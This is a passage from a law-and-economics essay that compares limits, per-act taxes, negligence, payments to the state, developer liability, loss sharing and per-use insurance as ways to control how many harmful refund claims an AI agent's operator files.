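| Rule | Orders a minute on a busy day | Orders a minute on a quiet day | Average welfare lost a minute |
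|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | $0 |
| Charge of 2 cents an order | 10,000 | 0 | $75 |
| Charge of 1 cent an order | 20,000 | 10,000 | $925 |
| Neither | 30,000 | 20,000 | $2,875 |

Here the limit is right every day, while a charge set for busy days stops all trading on quiet ones. Orders vary so little in value that a charge one cent too low doubles their number, and the harm rises sharply once the exchange is full. Weitzman gives the example of planes for an emergency rescue, where setting a price for flights would be a bad way to get the right number because too few would mean disaster.

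The exchange could do equally well with a charge equal to the harm, starting at the 10,001st order. The advantage of a limit is therefore over a flat charge, which is simpler to run. Limits can also be cheaper to enforce, because checking whether someone has passed a threshold is often easier than measuring by how much.

### Splitting acts among accounts

Owners can avoid a per-company limit by setting up more companies, just as they can avoid a duty that applies only to large companies. Regulation F's call limit applies to each debt, so a collector can make more calls without any new companies. If a hospital bills ten visits as separate debts, its collector can make 70 calls a week before a court presumes harassment. The CFPB closed this gap for student loans by counting all loans under one account number as a single debt.

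The Market Access Rule adds up everything a customer does through one broker, so the customer can't get extra thresholds by opening more accounts there. But a customer who uses ten brokers may still get ten thresholds, and no single broker sees the total.

A limit is safer when it is attached to something the sender can't multiply. If a rule allowed only one open claim per parcel, the owner of fifteen refund companies would gain nothing by filing through all of them. To control the total, a regulator could issue 7,000 tradable permits a day for the whole industry. Fifteen companies would need as many permits as one company filing the same claims, and new firms would have to buy permits from existing ones. The permits would go to the claims worth most, but the regulator would still have to choose the total and would run the same risk of getting it wrong on busy and quiet days.

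### Breaking a limit as proof of negligence

A limit can also help people who sue for negligence. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute without a good excuse counts as negligence. In a 1920 New York case about a buggy that travelled at night without the lights a statute required, Judge Benjamin Cardozo called the omission "negligence in itself". Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence, or presume negligence but let the defendant rebut the presumption.

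A victim can use the violation of a statute to prove negligence only if the statute aims to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. Suppose a city allows a company 100 drone deliveries a day over a neighbourhood, and the drone making the 101st delivery hits a pedestrian. If the city set the limit to reduce collisions, the pedestrian has a strong case, because the drone shouldn't have been flying. If the city set it to reduce noise, the pedestrian would have to prove negligence in some other way.

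If the merchants sued, a legal limit of 7,000 claims a day would spare the court from deciding what number was reasonable. But negligence per se usually supplies only the standard of care, and many courts would still find that the firm had no duty to protect the merchants from purely financial loss. The legislature would therefore do better to give merchants an express right to sue, as Congress did for people harassed by debt collectors.

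If merchants could sue and actually collected damages, the firm could exceed the limit by paying an average of $2 per extra claim, as it could under a court-set limit. With a limit of 5,000, it would file 9,000 claims on busy days and 5,000 on quiet days, which is the right number in each case. A fixed cap of 5,000 would block 4,000 worthwhile claims on every busy day.

Staying within the limit wouldn't prove that the firm had been careful. American courts generally treat a statute's requirements as a minimum standard of care, so a merchant could still sue over the tenth claim of the day if the firm had skipped the $1 check.

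## Negligence combined with taxes, insurance or a shared loss

If merchants can sue over careless claims, the refund firm has a reason to check each one, but it has no reason to take into account the $2 of harm that a checked claim still does on average. A legislature could keep negligence liability to encourage checking and add a separate payment based on the number of claims. That payment doesn't have to go to the merchants.

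### A tax on each claim

Shavell suggests the simplest version in a footnote to the 1980 article, which is to combine negligence with a tax on the injurer's activity. With a tax of $2 a claim, the refund firm maximises 10y − y²/2 − y − 2y, so it files 7,000 claims a day, just as it would under strict liability. The state collects $14,000 a day, the merchants still bear $14,000 of losses, and welfare is $24,500.

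The $2 tax has to be combined with the negligence rule because the tax alone gives the firm no reason to check its claims. The firm would pay the same tax either way, so it would skip the checks and file 8,000 claims, and welfare would be only $8,000. The best tax without the negligence rule is $5, which leads to 5,000 unchecked claims and welfare of $12,500. So if courts find that the firm owes merchants no duty, a tax can't make up for the missing negligence rule.

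The combination gives both the injurer and the victim the right incentives, which no liability rule can do by itself. As before, let s be the victim's care and t the victim's activity level, so that expected harm is y · t · l(x, s). The tax on each of the injurer's acts, τ, is set at t* · l(x*, s*).

- The injurer takes due care, owes no damages, and picks y to maximise a(x*, y) − y · τ. The tax equals the harm that one more act does, so this gives the best y.
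- The victim bears all the harm, and picks t to maximise h(s*, t) − y* · t · l(x*, s*). This gives the best t.

Unlike damages, the tax doesn't relieve the victim of any of the loss.

The merchants' claim-handling software costs them $4,000 a day and cuts the harm per claim to 80 cents. Fully compensated merchants wouldn't buy it, but under a tax they bear their own losses, so they do. A tax of 80 cents then leads to 8,200 claims and welfare of about $29,600, and no court has to decide what a sensible merchant would spend on a wrong claim. If the tax stayed at $2 by mistake, welfare would still be $28,900.

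### What the tax authority has to know

The authority needs to know how many claims the firm files, which is in the firm's log, and how much harm the average checked claim does. It could estimate the harm by investigating a random sample of 1,000 claims, of which about 40 would be wrong. The estimate would typically be off by about 31 cents a claim.

Small errors in the tax cause little loss. If the tax is too high or too low by d, the loss is d²/2k, so an error of 31 cents wastes about $50 a day. A tax of $1, half the right amount, achieves three-quarters of the possible gain, and any tax below $4 is better than none.

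The authority doesn't have to prove which merchant lost money on which claim, or whether an excess claim caused the loss. It also doesn't need to know what claims are worth to the firm, which was the main difficulty with having a court set a limit. Splitting the business into fifteen companies doesn't reduce the total tax, and new firms pay it from their first claim. If claims bring an unpriced benefit of $1.50 each, the authority can lower the tax to 50 cents, and the negligence rule will keep the firm checking its claims.

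A uniform tax works less well if deployers differ in risk. Suppose two refund firms have the same benefits and the same $1 check as before. One deals with well-run couriers and does $1 of harm per claim, while the other does $3.

| Tax | Claims by the low-risk firm | Claims by the high-risk firm | Total welfare lost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 9,000 | $5,000 |
| $2 a claim for both | 7,000 | 7,000 | $1,000 |
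| $1 and $3 a claim | 8,000 | 6,000 | $0 |

The uniform tax removes most of the waste, but all of the improvement comes from the high-risk firm. The low-risk firm, which used to file 1,000 claims too many, now files 1,000 too few. A uniform tax also gives neither firm a reason to take precautions that courts don't examine, such as testing each new version of the model.

The authority could instead base each firm's tax on a sample of that firm's claims. Firms would then pay less tax if they tested their models or avoided badly run couriers. But a sample of 100 claims, which might be all that a small firm files in a month, gives an estimate that is typically off by about a dollar. That error is as large as the uniform tax's error here, so individual rates are only worthwhile for firms that file many claims.

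### Damages paid to the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) proposed a more radical scheme, which drops the negligence test as well. He assumes that every car drives itself, so no driver can be at fault. The scheme therefore needs to control only how safe a car people buy and how many miles they travel in it.

Suppose two such cars collide and each owner, A and B, loses $25,000. Under ordinary strict liability, A pays B $25,000 and B pays A $25,000. Each ends up $25,000 worse off, as if there were no liability. But the accident cost $50,000, and it wouldn't have happened if either of them had stayed at home.

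In Shavell's example, another 1,000 miles a year would involve A in 0.015 more accidents on average. That does $750 of harm, but A bears only $375 of it, so A will travel the extra miles even if they are worth just $400. Similarly, A won't spend $1,000 on a safer car that prevents $1,250 of harm, because A's own share of the saving is $625. (The farmers who burn their fields are in a different position. There each fire has one cause, so making its owner pay does change the owner's incentives.)

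Shavell's solution is to make both drivers strictly liable to the state. Each bears their own $25,000 loss and pays the state $25,000 for the other's. Each then faces the full $50,000 and chooses the right car and the right number of miles. Together they bear $100,000 for an accident that did $50,000 of harm, because they decide separately and each has to face the whole cost. That total would be excessive if they planned their journeys together.

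The rule works equally well if manufacturers, rather than owners, pay the state. A manufacturer would recover the money by charging buyers a fee of $375 per 1,000 miles. If it added a lump sum to the price of the car instead, buyers would consider only their own expected losses when deciding how far to travel. They would travel an extra 1,000 miles worth $400 to them because their expected losses from those miles would be $375. But the miles would also add $375 to the manufacturer's bill, which buyers cover through the price of the car. Buyers are therefore better off with the mileage fee.

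In *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner considers Shavell's idea too outlandish to appeal to lawmakers, and notes that Finsinger and Pauly proposed something similar in 1990. He adds that if Shavell is right, liability systems have been developing in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years. This is a weak argument about incentives, because compensation may have survived for other reasons. One good reason is that it gives victims a motive to come forward.

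Shavell accepts that the main weakness of his rule is the incentive to hide accidents, since the two owners could save $50,000 between them by doing so. He thinks the problem is manageable for self-driving cars, because their electronic systems will record every collision and owners can buy insurance for their own losses. He is unsure about using the rule more widely, partly because it adds less benefit where one side causes the harm and the other suffers it.

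If the refund firm paid the state $50 for every wrong claim, it would check its claims, test its models and file the right number, while merchants would still have a reason to buy their software. In theory this is better than a uniform tax. But a car's records show a collision, whereas a wrong refund claim looks just like a right one until the merchant investigates. A merchant who gains nothing by reporting a wrong claim may not bother, and the firm could offer the merchant $20 not to report it. The tax avoids this problem because it depends on the number of claims, which is recorded in the log, and on a sample that the authority investigates itself.

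### Leaving the remaining loss with the developer

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, make the same criticism of payments to the state and propose a rule that still compensates victims. Under this rule, a careless operator pays for the harm, and a careless victim bears it. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays the victim, whether or not the robot was defective. They call this manufacturer residual liability.

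The main purpose is to encourage research. Once a safer design exists, it makes every later use safer at no further cost, but courts can rarely tell how much research a manufacturer should have done. In one model, total harm is H/r, where r is the manufacturer's spending on research and H is proportional to how much people use the robot. A manufacturer that pays for the harm minimises r + H/r, so it spends r = √H. If people use the robot a hundred times as much, the manufacturer spends ten times as much on research.

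By itself, the rule does not control the number of acts. Guerra and colleagues prove that operators who take due care will use the robot too much, because the manufacturer now bears the cost of the accidents. They also prove that charging operators a fee for each use, equal to the expected harm from one more use, corrects this. They expect manufacturers to introduce such fees, since robots can record how often people use them. In the earlier example, a $2 charge from the developer brought the refund firm down to 7,000 claims in this way.

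Developers of AI models already charge many businesses for use, by the amount of text a model processes, but this price isn't based on harm. An agent that reads the courier's record before filing processes more text than one that doesn't, so recovering damages through this price would make checking more expensive.

A developer also sells the same model for different purposes. Suppose it has two customers, the refund firm and a firm that has the same benefits and running costs but uses the model for something harmless. If the developer can't tell them apart, it has to charge both $1 per act to cover the refund firm's $2 of harm. The refund firm then files 8,000 claims a day, still 1,000 too many, and the harmless firm performs 8,000 acts when 9,000 would be best. This wastes $1,000 a day, compared with $2,000 if nobody paid for the residual harm. A developer that releases a model for anyone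 to download can't charge for its use.

Guerra and colleagues prefer to put the loss on the manufacturer because it can pass costs on to operators through its prices, whereas operators would struggle to pass incentives back to the manufacturer. This seems right for someone who owns one robot, but it is less convincing for the refund firm, which can measure the error rates of competing models over thousands of claims and would pay more for an accurate model if it had to pay for the mistakes.

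Their proposal also excludes robots that need no human operator, on the ground that operators would then have no control worth encouraging. But someone still decides how many hours such a robot runs. As an agent becomes more autonomous, the deployer's care matters less and the deployer's decision about how much to use the agent matters more.

Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability?*, extends the rule to others who control the setting of an accident, such as toll road companies, which could charge by the mile, and swimming pool operators, which could charge by the hour. Similarly, an online marketplace that handled refund claims could charge by the claim, which measures the relevant activity better than the amount of text does. Parisi describes the rule as second-best because it assumes that these third parties' safety investments matter more than everyone else's activity levels.

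### Splitting the loss between careful parties

Courts could also divide the remaining loss between the firm and the merchant. Tort law has usually put all of it on one party, but according to *Sharing Residual Liability*, the seventeenth-century jurists Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf saw no obvious reason to make either party bear the whole loss when neither was at fault.

Sharing losses doesn't make either side less careful as long as careless people can't share theirs, although economists long objected that it would. If the refund firm pays half the loss when it has checked a claim and all of it when it hasn't, an unchecked claim costs it $5 in damages and a checked one costs $1 plus the price of the check, so it still checks.

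Sharing can work better than either extreme because the first step away from the right number of acts costs almost nothing and later steps cost more. Let A be what society loses if the firm bears none of the residual harm, and B what it loses from merchants' behaviour if they bear none. If the two problems don't affect each other and the firm pays a share σ, the total loss is about

(1 − σ)²A + σ²B.

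If A and B are both $2,000 a day, negligence and strict liability each waste $2,000 a day, while an equal split wastes only $1,000. More generally, the firm's best share is A/(A + B), so the side whose behaviour matters more should bear more of the loss.

If merchants bear half the loss on each wrong claim, for example, the software is still worth buying. Once they buy it, the harm per claim falls to 80 cents. The firm pays 40 cents of that, so it files 8,600 claims. Welfare is about $29,500, within $100 of the best result, and the court doesn't have to decide whether merchants should have bought the software.

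The paper recommends sharing mainly where the two activities are similarly risky or similarly valuable, or where one is riskier but also more valuable. It recommends putting the whole loss on one side where that side's activity is much riskier and no more valuable, as with someone who transports dynamite. A court would therefore need a rough idea of which side matters more, but it could choose a fixed fraction for a whole class of cases. Sharing makes the problem of small claims worse, because each merchant would still have to show that a claim was wrong but would recover only $25.

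### Insurance that charges for use

Insurance can weaken or preserve any of these charges, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the refund firm is strictly liable and buys insurance that covers all its damages, on condition that it checks its claims. If the premium is a flat $18,000 a day, one more claim costs the firm nothing beyond the check. It files 9,000 claims a day, the same as under negligence, and the insurer pays out what it collects. If the premium is instead $2 a claim, the firm files 7,000.

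The firm itself should prefer the premium per claim. With the flat premium, it pays for claims that weren't worth filing, so it gains $22,500 a day instead of $24,500.

Insurance doesn't make a firm pay for harm it isn't liable for, though. Under ordinary negligence, a careful firm owes merchants nothing for the harm its agents still cause, so an insurer has no reason to charge for that harm, however it calculates the premium.

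The best evidence on how volume, premiums and harm to others are related comes from driving. Edlin (2000), in *Per-Mile Premiums for Auto Insurance*, argues that Americans drive too much partly because their premiums depend only weakly on mileage. For example, State Farm, the largest American insurer, gave only a 15% discount in most states to people who expected to drive less than 7,500 miles a year, even though those people averaged about 3,600 miles and everyone else averaged 13,000.

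Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2005), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, estimated how much one more driver costs other people, using insurance costs and traffic density in each American state from 1987 to 1995. States with dense traffic have higher insurance costs, but they may also have different roads. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic therefore looked at whether costs rose when traffic became denser within the same state, after allowing for national trends. They also controlled for factors such as income, alcohol consumption and weather.

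In California, adding one typical driver raised other drivers' total insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year, depending on the model. The average California driver paid $744 in premiums. In North Dakota, where roads are much emptier, the estimate was about $10 and not statistically different from zero.

These figures are quite uncertain. The upper California estimate has a standard error of $1,068. The estimates also depend on a correction for errors in the official mileage data, based on the numbers of licensed drivers and registered vehicles. In the basic model, this correction roughly tripled the estimated effect of traffic. For Kyoto, where traffic is about as dense as in California, the same method gives only $248 to $802 per driver.

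The evidence that the effect exists is better than the evidence about its size. Romem and Shurtz (2016), in *The accident externality of driving*, used the sharp fall in Israeli traffic when the Sabbath begins, at a precisely defined time each Friday, and the rise after it ends. They too found that a person's decision to drive affects other drivers' accident risk. Religious observance causes these changes in traffic, so differences between roads can't explain the result.

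Edlin and Karaca-Mandic calculate that a tax equal to their estimates would have raised $220 billion a year nationally, assuming no fall in driving. They prefer taxing insurance premiums to taxing petrol, since premiums already reflect how risky each driver is. In California the tax would be roughly 200% to 400% of the premium. They doubt that Americans would accept it, and suggest requiring insurers to charge by the mile instead, which need not raise the average bill. In an earlier simulation, Edlin put the net benefit of per-mile charging at $12.7 billion a year, but he modelled drivers' responses rather than observing drivers who had switched.

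A premium per mile still charges only for the average harm. When two cars collide, each insurer pays for about one car's damage on average, although taking either car off the road would have prevented the damage to both. Crawlers that together slow down a website have the same problem. With ten of them, an insurer would charge each company $10 a day, but the tenth crawler adds $19 of harm a day. A tax would have to cover the difference. The refund firm's claims don't make each other more harmful, so a premium of $2 a claim is enough.

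### Insurance for AI agents

An insurer that wanted to charge for each act could measure an AI agent's activity more easily than most drivers' mileage. Car insurers have often relied on drivers' own guesses about how far they will drive in the next year, whereas an agent's log counts its acts as it performs them. The insurer would still need to make sure that the firm hadn't altered the log.

Some insurers have focused more on avoiding AI risks than on pricing them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, written by the data company Verisk, that exclude harm connected with generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Such an exclusion would preserve the charge for volume for a strictly liable refund firm with enough money, because the firm itself would pay $2 in expected damages on every claim. But the merchants would have nobody to collect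 from if the firm had no money.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It could cover a refund firm whose agent started confusing days and months. But it doesn't cover the one claim in twenty-five that the agent normally gets wrong, so its premium can't act as a charge for ordinary residual harm.

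Insurers often base business liability premiums on a company's sales, but this is only a weak charge for volume. To cover the refund firm's damages under strict liability, the premium would have to be about 35% of its revenue. The firm would then file about 8,500 claims a day, and welfare would be $23,400, less than halfway from the flat premium's result to the best one. The least valuable claims bring in the least revenue, so they add the least to the premium, though they do as much harm as the others. On a shipping overcharge that earns the firm 50 cents and costs 10 cents to check, the premium would be about 17 cents. The firm would still file the claim, and the merchant would lose $2 on average.
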